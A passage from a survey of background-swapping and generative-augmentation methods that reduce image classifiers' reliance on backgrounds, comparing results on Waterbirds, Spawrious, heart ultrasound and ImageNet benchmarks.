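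Other recent evidence is mixed. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compares how DINOv2 and the original DINO group pictures of primates. DINO had a group for siamangs on grass, while DINOv2 grouped siamangs across a variety of settings. This suggests that DINOv2 relies less on backgrounds, but the comparison covers only a few examples. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes a harsher test, which trains a classifier on frozen features with one image per class and then tests it on images with misleading backgrounds. With randomly chosen training images, DINOv2 scored 68.1% on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures, and MoCo-v3, a successor of MoCo-v2, scored 31.8%. On Waterbirds, MoCo-v3 scored higher, at 67.4% compared with 57.1% for DINOv2. With so few training images, the scores depend heavily on which images are chosen.

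A newer family of methods, JEPA, trains a network to predict embeddings instead of pixels. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, measured how far the embedding of a flower photograph moved when they edited it. Covering the flower's centre moved it by 4.42 on average, and tinting the background moved it by 3.48, so the background had a large influence. They had trained this model to predict the effects of such edits but did not report the same measurements for an ordinary JEPA model, so the effect of that training is unknown.

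In *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) cut objects out of one photograph and paste them into another, so that the two views share only the object. They train the network to give the original and the pasted copy similar descriptions. Trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn masks, their model scored 57.4% on ImageNet, compared with 47.2% for a version that matched whole images. The two versions also differ in other ways, including a loss that separates neighbouring objects, so pasting may account for only part of the 10-point gap.

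Zaazou and Thomas replace the second view with a fixed target, which is a frozen network's output for the object without any background. They train a second network to produce the same output when the object appears in many random scenes. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies contrastive training to pairs of images with the same object and different generated backgrounds. No one seems to have directly repeated the 2021 comparison yet by training a DINO-style model with and without background swaps.

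## Training when background and label almost always agree

Backgrounds in ImageNet are only loosely tied to labels. Dogs, for example, appear on lawns, sofas and snow. The problem is harder when nearly every training photograph of a class has the same kind of background, and hardest when all of them do, because the training set then has few or no pictures whose background is typical of a different class. Background swapping can create such pictures.

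### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study this case. They started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an outline of every bird, and sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) and landbirds (all the rest). They then pasted each bird onto a photograph of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

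The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly. In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water, because if only 5% of each class were on the mismatched background, as in training, there would be too few of those birds to measure accuracy on. Even with this split, the validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, according to *SAGE* (2026).

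Networks seem to memorise the exceptions under standard training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of test images from its worst group. When they penalised large weights strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images.

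### Why reweighting needs the rare groups

Many remedies give the rare groups more influence. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

Group DRO loss = maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and makes larger updates for images from heavily weighted groups. If the network memorises every training image, all four losses fall to zero and there is no difference left for the weights to correct, so Group DRO needs the strong penalty too. With it, worst-group test accuracy reached 84.6%, and a correction that favours small groups raised this to 90.5%. In a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for simply drawing all four groups equally often.

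*Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose training images, also measures the effect of the group mix. Training on a random subset of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, while a random subset with more images from the rare groups gave 63.7%. Difficult images in the same mix gave only 52.2%, so the choice of images within the groups mattered about as much as the mix.

None of this works if the training set has no waterbirds on land at all. Let n be the number of images in a group, ℓ their average loss and w the group's weight. Reweighting minimises

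weighted loss = sum over groups of w × n × ℓ

If a group is absent from the training data, its n is 0, so no weight can change the sum. Group DRO has the same problem because it takes the maximum loss over only the groups in the training data. If those groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the rule "water means waterbird" and the correct rule both have zero loss in each group, so reweighting the groups does not favor the rule that uses the bird.

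### How AutoBackSwap makes the missing groups

AutoBackSwap, which Roder and Schweighofer introduced in June 2026, constructs the missing combinations from the images that exist.

1. **Label some patches.** A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the bird. For Waterbirds, one annotator did this for 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. **Train a detector.** A small network learns from these labels to estimate, for each square of any training image, the probability that it shows the bird.
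3. **Separate bird and scenery.** A strict threshold decides which squares go into the cutout, and a looser one decides which squares to delete from the background.
4. **Fill the holes.** AOT-GAN, a ready-made generative model, completes each background.
5. **Recombine.** The program draws a bird and a background independently, rotates, resizes and shifts the bird, and pastes it in.
6. **Train.** The classifier makes a standard update on the result, with the bird's label, and the program returns to step 5.

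The two thresholds in step 3 guard against different errors. Suppose the detector gives a square at the edge of a wing a probability of 0.5. With a strict threshold of 0.7, the square stays out of the cutout, so less of the lake travels with the bird. With a loose threshold of 0.3, the square also disappears from the background, leaving no half wing for AOT-GAN to complete. (These numbers are invented. Roder and Schweighofer set theirs by looking at sample results.)

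Step 5 would ideally choose a type of scenery at random and then a background of that type, but this requires someone to have labelled the backgrounds. AutoBackSwap uses the class labels instead. It picks "landbird" or "waterbird" with equal probability, regardless of the bird it is about to paste, and takes the background from a random image of that class. About 5% of landbird backgrounds and 95% of waterbird backgrounds show water, so the chance of drawing water is

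½ × 5% + ½ × 95% = 50%

If every training image has the usual background for its class, the class label identifies the background perfectly, so using it in place of a background label gives the same result. The table shows the expected result of one pass through such a training set.

| Group | Full training set | Rare groups removed | After swapping the reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | about 1,749 |
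| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | about 1,749 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | about 529 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | about 529 |

Roder and Schweighofer also tried drawing from all backgrounds at once, which on the full training set would make only about 26% of the new backgrounds water. Worst-group accuracy without the rare groups was 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for drawing by class, a difference within the spread between runs. This makes sense because both versions choose the background independently of the bird. Changes to the masks or the infilling can matter more than this choice.

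### Results on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 with and without the 240 images in the rare groups, and tested each version on all four groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | With rare groups | Without rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
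| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Removing 5% of the training images lowered worst-group accuracy by 41.5 points with standard training and by 0.8 points with AutoBackSwap. The standard network then scored 33.4% on its worst group, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly relying on the background there. Retraining the last layer, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, was almost as good as AutoBackSwap when rare groups were available, but worse than standard training alone when they weren't.

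AutoBackSwap's lead is less certain when the training set includes rare groups. Group DRO scored 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments but 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues'. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, whereas Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy to avoid relying on background labels. Someone who has those labels might do nearly as well with Group DRO as with AutoBackSwap.

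For the column without rare groups, Roder and Schweighofer reused the settings they had tuned for each method with those groups in training, partly on worst-group validation accuracy. Nobody who lacked counterexamples could tune this way. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, since they all had the same help, but the 92.2% may be a little optimistic.

Chang and colleagues' method came closest, but it had the advantage of an exact outline of every bird. As on ImageNet-9, it adds factual images (altered background) and counterfactual images (bird removed). In their own 2021 experiments, Chang and colleagues included the rare groups in training and split the test set by whether each bird appeared on its usual background.

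| Training images | Usual background | Flipped background |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| + factual, noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| + counterfactual, generative model | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| + both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Adding a penalty on the influence of pixels outside the bird raised the last figure to 90.6%. Counterfactual images had a larger effect here than on ImageNet-9, possibly because there are only two classes. The counterfactual label "not a waterbird" then means "landbird", so the network learns to call an empty lake "landbird". This directly counters the shortcut and could also explain the accuracy lost on usual backgrounds.

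Filling the bird's place with repeated strips of background raised accuracy on Waterbirds images with flipped backgrounds from 76.1% to 81.6%, although the same filling had lowered accuracy on every mixed version of ImageNet-9. This difference fits the suspicion that the network had learned to treat strips as evidence against a class, because the mixed images contain such strips and Waterbirds images don't.

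With a vision transformer and no rare groups, the method of Chang and colleagues dropped to 45.5%, while AutoBackSwap scored 89.8%. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the methods for the new network, so unsuitable settings may account for part of the gap. But AutoBackSwap also trains the network on waterbirds in real forests, which it has to classify in the test, whereas the other method mainly trains it how to classify noise and empty scenes.

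### Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles

By 2023, Group DRO scored about 90% on Waterbirds, which left little room for improvement. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) offered a harder benchmark of 152,064 pictures made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The pictures show four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) against six backgrounds (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). Lynch and colleagues used a captioning model to describe each picture and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

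The benchmark has two designs, each with three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own usual background in training. At the easy level, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data and 87% in another are in a desert. The rest are on a beach, a background that all the breeds share. At test time, every bulldog is on dirt, the usual background for labradors in training.

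In the many-to-many design, two dog breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds appear only on a second pair. At test time, each pair of breeds appears on the other pair's backgrounds. A network could fit the training data perfectly by using the background to narrow the choice to two breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them, but it would then get every test image wrong.

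Real networks did better than that. With standard training, Lynch and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 71.3% accuracy at the hard one-to-one level and 58.7% at the hard many-to-many level. Group DRO scored 77.0% and 60.9%. All the methods they tested reached 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds.

Roder and Schweighofer ran AutoBackSwap on Spawrious with 400 labelled images. This time they derived the patch labels from masks made by SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model, which also supplied full masks for the method of Chang and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Their names for the many-to-many levels follow the benchmark's code, which assigns them differently from the paper.

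| Level | Standard training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP, no training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
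| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

Group DRO helps in the one-to-one design, which has a few exceptions, but does slightly worse than standard training in the many-to-many design, which has none. AutoBackSwap and the method of Chang and colleagues work well in both designs, and neither is clearly better than the other. AutoBackSwap leads at four levels, but two of these leads are well within the spread between runs, and it doesn't beat standard training at the easy one-to-one level.

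CLIP has the best worst-group accuracy at three of the six levels, and it is best or tied in seven of twelve comparisons when average accuracy is included. It was not trained on Spawrious, so it could not learn the shortcut in the skewed images. Roder and Schweighofer also suggest that dog pictures are common in CLIP's training data and that breeds are not strongly linked to these backgrounds there. For someone classifying dog breeds, using a large existing model may well be better than trying to fix a small one.

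On Waterbirds, the same CLIP model scored 31.5% in its worst group, lower than a model given standard training on the full set. (Zaazou and Thomas got 51.3% from CLIP, perhaps because they used another version or different wording.) The class names may partly explain CLIP's low score, because "waterbird" suggests a setting as much as a list of species. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions about images, reached 70.6% when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction.

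Roder and Schweighofer also made a small benchmark, Spurious Vehicles, with the image generator FLUX.1-schnell. It has 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, in the many-to-many design. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with standard training and 4.8% with Group DRO. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% with its learned detector and 90.1% with full masks, while the method of Chang and colleagues, also with full masks, reached 87.5%. Separating the object from its surroundings, which both methods do, matters far more on this benchmark than their differences.

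### Why more augmentation made matters worse

It takes less work to vary the training images in general ways and hope this stops the classifier from relying on backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer combined three common techniques. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, and ColorJitter randomly changes colours and brightness.

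With the extra techniques, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without rare groups fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. On Spawrious it fell at every level, most sharply at the easy one-to-one level, from 89.1% to 31.6%. Validation accuracy on Waterbirds was about the same with and without the techniques, so the drop there wasn't due to the network failing to learn. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the techniques strengthen the bias towards backgrounds, but didn't test each one separately.

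CutMix seems the most likely cause of the damage. A rectangle cut from a waterbird photograph often contains more lake than bird but still adds a share of the label "waterbird", so the network learns to treat lake alone as evidence for the class. Mixup alone seems harmless, at least when the training set includes exceptions, since it barely changed accuracy on flipped backgrounds in Chang and colleagues' experiments (76.7% against 76.1%). The damage also depends on the network. A vision transformer trained without rare groups scored 19.4% with the three techniques and 21.4% without them.

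### Pasted birds and generated dogs

Every image in Waterbirds was made by pasting a bird onto a background, including the images used to train the standard network. AutoBackSwap's advantage therefore can't come from familiarity with cut edges, which is a concern with ImageNet-9. But pasting also makes the bird look the same on every background. A real mallard sits low in the water on a lake and shows its legs on a lawn, and a benchmark that pastes the same cutout into both scenes omits such differences. A method that trains on pasted birds relies on the same assumption used to make the test images, that a bird's appearance doesn't depend on its background.

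Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles avoid cut edges because the generator draws the object and the scene together. But their pictures follow templates. Every Spawrious prompt specifies a "close up" with cinematic lighting, and the vehicle prompts enforce consistent framing. Large, clearly visible objects are probably easier to detect and cut out than those in ordinary photographs.

With one exception, each kind of test background in these benchmarks also appears in training with some other class. The exception is the medium one-to-one level of Spawrious, where the test corgis are on snow, which is absent from the training images. Swapping can therefore produce almost all the test combinations, so the results give little idea of how well AutoBackSwap would do with backgrounds missing from the training set, such as a gull in a car park when no training image shows a car park.

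Success on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of real photographs. They proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the ranking of methods should agree with the rankings on other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty.

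Waterbirds does well on all three. The ordinary photographs of IN-9L fail all three, but this doesn't undermine the BG-Gap, which uses the edited versions. The spurious correlation is not the main source of difficulty in NICO++, so a method designed to remove one can help less there. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

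### Heart ultrasound

Medical scans offer a test on real images. A heart ultrasound is a fan-shaped image on a black background, and the scanner prints text and measurements around it. A classifier has to identify the view, the angle from which the operator imaged the heart, before any other automatic analysis. The text and measurements can correlate with the view, and they vary with the scanner and the hospital.

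Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024), in *BackMix*, cut out the sector and placed it on the surroundings of another random training image. Filling the gap is easy here because it is naturally black. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 14,569 images of four views from one medical centre in Boston. They tested it on new patients from that centre and on 2,565 images of healthy volunteers from 18 sites in 15 countries.

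| Training | Same centre | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| Black surroundings | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Shuffled surroundings | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% |

BackMix removed about a third of the errors at other sites but lowered the score by 0.8 points at the original centre, where the printed text still helps. Bransby and colleagues say it did better than black surroundings because swapped images still look like real scans. CutMix slightly improved accuracy at both the original centre and the other sites, but heat maps of the influential pixels showed that models trained with it relied more on the area outside the sector than ordinarily trained models did. This is at least consistent with the suspicion about CutMix on Waterbirds.

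They also tested how few masks are enough. With masks for 5% of the training images, about 730, and swaps only among those, accuracy at other sites was 90.8%. Weighting the swapped images more heavily in the loss raised it to 91.4%. The weights are 1 + λ(1 − f) for swapped images and 1 − λf for the rest, where f is the swapped fraction and λ sets the strength. With f = 0.05 and λ = 1, a swapped image has a weight of 1.95 and any other image 0.95, which keeps the average weight at 1.

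The usual alternative is to black out everything outside the sector, both in training and in use. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification* (2026) does this for heart scans, and *OvAi Focus* (2026), software for ultrasound of the ovaries, uses a network to find the sector first. This removes the printed text entirely, but every new scan needs a mask, whereas BackMix needs masks only during training. A bad mask can also make the prediction wrong. *Bg-Mix* (2026) also mixes backgrounds, but to train object detectors for electron microscopy rather than classifiers.

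These scans contain other shortcuts besides text. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), networks learned to tell heart ultrasound datasets apart by their cropping, framing and imaging artefacts. Swapping the surroundings can break the link between the label and anything outside the ultrasound sector, but any artefacts inside the sector stay in the image with the heart.

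## Backgrounds made by generative models

Cut-and-paste can only recombine scenes already in the dataset. A generative model, trained on a large collection of pictures to make new ones, can generate a missing scene from a short text description, called a prompt.

A generative model can also make the object fit the scene. A duck cut out of a photo of a sunny lake and pasted into a forest at dusk is still brightly lit, casts no shadow, and may have a rim of blue water around it. Roder and Schweighofer list unrealistic placements among the limitations of AutoBackSwap, their cut-and-paste method, and suggest that generative models could combine object and background more consistently.

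A generated background fits the object better than a swapped-in photograph only if the model generates the scene around the object. If the model generates an empty forest and a program then pastes in a duck, the duck fits no better than it would in a photograph of a forest.

### An early attempt that generated the object too

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) built a generator with separate networks for an object's shape, its surface texture and the background. Each network can draw from a different ImageNet class, so an image might have the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene as its background. They trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and generated images and tested it on ImageNet-9.

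| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and generated images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |

The gap narrowed by 4.0 points, but 2.8 points of that came from lower accuracy on Mixed-Same and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on Mixed-Rand. In the same year, Ryali and colleagues got a similar gap of 3.8 points by pasting objects onto real backgrounds during self-supervised training, and their network was more accurate on both sets.

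Sauer and Geiger partly attribute the remaining gap to the difference between generated and real images. That difference could also explain the lost accuracy, but the backgrounds may not be the main cause, because the objects were generated too. Most later methods instead start from a photograph of a real object.

### How masked diffusion infilling works

Most of these methods use diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures, anywhere from a light grain to complete static, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and the network removes the noise in small steps, guided by a prompt. Masked infilling does this only in the part of the picture that needs replacing:

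1. A segmentation model finds the object, and the program marks everything else as the area to fill.
2. The program replaces that area with noise.
3. The network receives the noisy picture, the mask, the intact object and a prompt such as "a forest floor".
4. It makes the marked area slightly less noisy, in a way that suits both the prompt and the object.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the noise is gone.

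Because the network receives the object at every step, it can draw ripples around a duck or continue a branch under its feet. It can't relight the duck, so the scene has to match the light in the original photograph. The duck also stays the same size and in the same place, whereas cut-and-paste can move and resize it.

A generative model that draws the background to suit the object may restore part of the correlation that the new background was supposed to break. The model was trained on ordinary pictures, where ducks and water often appear together, so when prompted to draw a forest around a duck, it might add a pond. Choosing the background without regard to the object avoids this.

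Diffusion is also slow. Roder and Schweighofer chose a faster kind of generator for AutoBackSwap because diffusion needs dozens of steps per image and its results often look only slightly better. Nauen and colleagues, whose ForAug method uses infilling to remove objects from backgrounds, report processing 5,339 images per hour on one high-end graphics processor with LaMa, a non-diffusion model, but only 374 with the diffusion-based Attentive Eraser.

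### Four new backgrounds for every bird

In July 2026, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav applied diffusion infilling to Waterbirds and two other datasets in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. They used FLUX.1-Fill to redraw the background of each training image four times. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor.

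The program then pastes the original bird back on top to undo any changes the infilling made to it. It uses a slightly shrunken mask with a blurred edge, where the values lie between 0 and 1, so the outline fades into the scene. At a value of 0.5, for example, a bird pixel with a brightness of 200 and a background pixel of 40 give 120. Finally, the program runs an object detector on each picture and discards those in which the detector no longer finds the bird.

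Every bird gets two water backgrounds and two land backgrounds, whatever its class. The table applies that rule to the 4,756 listed training images, 39 fewer than in the standard set.

| Group | Original images | Originals and variants |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 10,862 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 7,548 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 2,204 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,018 | 3,166 |

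The share of birds on their usual background falls from about 95% to 59%. It doesn't reach 50% because the originals are still in the set. (The counts that Yadav, Sharma and Yadav publish have the same total, but seem to list each variant under its original background.)

The variants then serve as pairs for contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match two variants of the same bird. The exact scene therefore no longer identifies the pair. The type of scenery can still help a little, because in two of the six possible pairs of prompts, both backgrounds are water or both are land.

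After this matching stage, they train the network with labels, first weighting all groups equally and then using Group DRO. The table shows the worst-group accuracy they report on Waterbirds.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Group labels used in |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | Neither |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | Training and validation |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | Validation |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4% | Validation |
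| FLUX variants without matching | 89.6% | Training and validation |
| FLUX variants with matching | 92.5% | Training and validation |

Matching adds 2.9 points, which supports their argument that generated images help more when the network has to treat variants of one object alike. Without matching, the network does 2.0 points worse than Group DRO does with no generated images. This comparison is rough, because the training settings may suit the full method better than the reduced one, but it provides no evidence that adding the new scenes as ordinary training images helps.

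How the model is fine-tuned matters at least as much as the matching. Worst-group accuracy fell to 85.8% when the early layers had the same learning rate as the rest, and to 87.7% when Group DRO started immediately.

On Waterbirds, generated scenes have no clear advantage over recombining real ones. Decompose-and-Compose, which builds new training images from parts of existing ones, is only 0.1 points behind. AutoBackSwap reached 93.0% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments without using background labels to train the classifier. The FLUX method needs those labels for both the original images and the variants, although the variants' labels come from the prompt. Waterbirds may also be unlikely to reveal an advantage, because its training images already contain the kinds of scenery in the test images.

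The other two datasets test classifiers on new surroundings. In the MetaShift subset, the training cats are on sofas and beds and the training dogs are near benches and bicycles, while all the test animals are on shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 81.7% with the FLUX method, 78.3% with Decompose-and-Compose and 61.3% with standard training. This is the study's best evidence that generated scenes help, but the lead over Decompose-and-Compose is uncertain because the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, and results varied by about 2 points between runs.

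Yadav, Sharma and Yadav deliberately left the two test settings, autumn and dim light, out of the prompts for the NICO++ subset of foxes and wolves. The FLUX method scored 87.4% and last-layer retraining scored 87.3%, and both scores varied by nearly 4 points.

*DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025) takes the reverse approach, keeping the real background and regenerating the object. To get a waterbird on land, the method can start with a photo of a landbird on land and change the bird. The new label is then correct only if the generator drew a convincing waterbird. In the July 2026 comparison, this method scored 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift.

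### Editing the whole picture

A generator can also change the setting without a mask. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, called ALIA. One model writes captions for the training images, and GPT-4 condenses them into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as "walking on a dirt trail with twigs and branches". Stable Diffusion then edits each photograph to match a description.

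Without a mask to protect it, the animal can change too, so ALIA filters the edits in two steps. It first uses CLIP to remove pictures that no longer show the right kind of subject. It then runs a classifier trained on the original images and rejects an edit if the probability of the predicted class reaches that class's threshold. Each class's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label in training. A confident prediction that is correct probably means the edit changed too little to be useful, while one that is wrong probably means the edit altered the animal.

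This reasoning can fail when the classifier relies on backgrounds. Suppose the threshold for "landbird" is 0.95, and Stable Diffusion successfully moves a gull into a forest. A classifier that has learned to associate forests with landbirds might assign "landbird" a probability of 0.97, and the filter would reject a good edit. This was a real risk on Waterbirds because Dunlap and colleagues kept the 5% of images that break the pattern out of the training set, according to the notes published with their code. They don't report how many useful edits the filter removed.

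For each dataset, Dunlap and colleagues compared ALIA with other augmentation methods and with adding the held-out real images, using the same number of added images per class each time. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds by 7% over the other augmentation methods. In overall accuracy, it beat everything except the added real data.

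On a set of camera-trap photographs with seven classes, ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%. Every alternative, including using about 2,000 real photographs from new locations, was at least 7 points lower. The result doesn't show that generated photographs are generally better than real ones, because the descriptions of the settings came from empty pictures taken at the test locations. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this explains some of the lead.

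ALIA's early results also need care, because its developers later found a bug in how their code saved trained networks. When they reran the experiments, traditional augmentation beat ALIA at telling bird species apart on the CUB dataset.

Later methods use the classifier's mistakes to choose what to generate. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises ALIA for fixing its prompts before generating images, with no way to revise them afterwards. It adds feedback from the classifier and reports better results than ALIA with less generated data. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) find the image regions that a trained classifier wrongly relies on and generate new training images based on them. Their method doesn't need background labels.

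### Real objects on generated scenes

The simplest way to preserve the object is not to pass it through the generator. Rahat, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI*, chose this approach after other methods altered a prairie chicken when they tried to change its surroundings. Generating a picture from text alone lost the coloured ring on the bird's neck, editing the whole picture turned the bird into something like a parrot, and infilling put the ring in the wrong place.

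Rahat and colleagues' method, AGA, cuts out the real object and pastes it onto a scene generated by Stable Diffusion XL. A language model writes the prompts by combining one of 3 instructions, one of 18 places and one of 13 times of day or seasons, which gives 702 combinations. The prompts must not name the class, so the generator is less likely to add a second object of that class or to match the scenery to it. The scenes therefore fit the objects less well, and Rahat and colleagues say that AGA sometimes puts objects in unsuitable ones.

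The test of AGA used ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 13,046 training and 500 validation images. Adding the generated images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.8% to 94.6%, and a ResNet-101's from 78.4% to 93.6%. Without them, the ResNet-101 scored 10.4 points lower than the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that the larger networks had not trained well on so few images. With the same settings, a larger training set also gives a network more updates, so some of the gain probably had little to do with backgrounds.

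Nauen and colleagues removed that advantage when they compared AGA with ForAug, which uses real backgrounds. They trained every method with the same recipe and number of updates. AGA received two generated images for each original, and the baseline was CutMix.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-Ti | ViT-S | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 88.5% | 90.2% | 73.6% | 78.9% | None |
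| AGA | 88.8% | 89.8% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 99.8 GPU-hours |
| ForAug | 89.9% | 91.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 2.5 GPU-hours |

ViT-Ti and ViT-S are small vision transformers. With the same number of updates, AGA loses its advantage on the ResNet-50 and scores 0.4 points below CutMix, but it helps the transformers by 1.6 to 1.7 points. ForAug has the highest average for all four networks, but it leads AGA by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. That is a difference of two to ten images out of 500, and the smallest lead is well within the spread between runs.

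The difference in preparation time is much clearer. AGA took 40 times as long as ForAug to prepare its images. At that rate, AGA would need roughly 10,000 GPU-hours for all of ImageNet, compared with about 240 for ForAug. ForAug infills each background once and then makes new combinations during training with almost no extra compute, whereas AGA generates a scene for every new image. AGA could reuse its scenes too, because it draws them without the object, so part of the difference is due to a design choice.

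### Are generated backgrounds better than real ones?

A fair test would change only the source of the backgrounds and keep the same cutouts, sizes, positions and number of images. None of these studies does that. ForAug and AGA come closest, but ForAug also moves and resizes objects, softens their edges and makes new combinations of objects and backgrounds in every pass through the data. AGA's images stay fixed, and Nauen and colleagues note that its published code doesn't control position and size. The accuracies therefore don't establish whether ForAug did better because it used real backgrounds.

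Nauen and colleagues do give a reason to prefer real backgrounds. Random pasting changes which objects appear with which backgrounds but keeps the dataset's original backgrounds, while a generator changes the backgrounds as well. If it gives every lake a golden sunrise, the classifier trains on fewer of the grey lakes that will appear in the images it later has to classify. This matters less when the original dataset already lacks the kinds of backgrounds those images will have.

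*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion to edit or create training images for several benchmarks, including ImageNet-9, and also tried real images retrieved from the generator's training data. Generated images beat earlier augmentation techniques, but retrieved images were competitive in several cases. Some of a generator's value may therefore come from its huge training collection, which can also be searched directly. The retrieved images were whole images, so the experiment doesn't compare backgrounds for the same object.

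*Not Just Pretty Pictures* also compares ways of writing prompts, guiding the generator and filtering its output. The method of guiding the generator, such as starting from an existing photograph, made the most difference. Filtering did not help consistently.

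## Which steps of the swap matter

Building a background swap means deciding how to draw the mask, how to fill the hole in the background, which background to use, how many unedited photographs to keep, and how to treat the edges of the pasted object. Comparisons between methods usually change several of these at once. The ForAug and AutoBackSwap papers also vary the steps of their own methods one at a time, which makes it easier to tell what each step contributes.

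Nauen and colleagues started from crude cut-and-paste and added the parts of ForAug one by one. At each stage they trained the small transformer ViT-S on ImageNet and tested it on ordinary photographs. Trained without any pasting, ViT-S scored 79.1%.

| Step, added to all the steps above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto unedited photographs | 31.6% |
| Object size varied | 43.0% |
| Old object removed and the hole filled | 68.7% |
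| Unedited photographs mixed into training | 81.2% |
| Edges softened | 81.3% |
| Mostly infilled backgrounds dropped | 81.4% |

The gain from each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. Infilling came before mixing, so its 25.7-point gain is the difference between two networks that never trained on unedited photographs. Infilling would probably add much less to a network that already trains partly on unedited photographs.

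### Masks that are too large or too small

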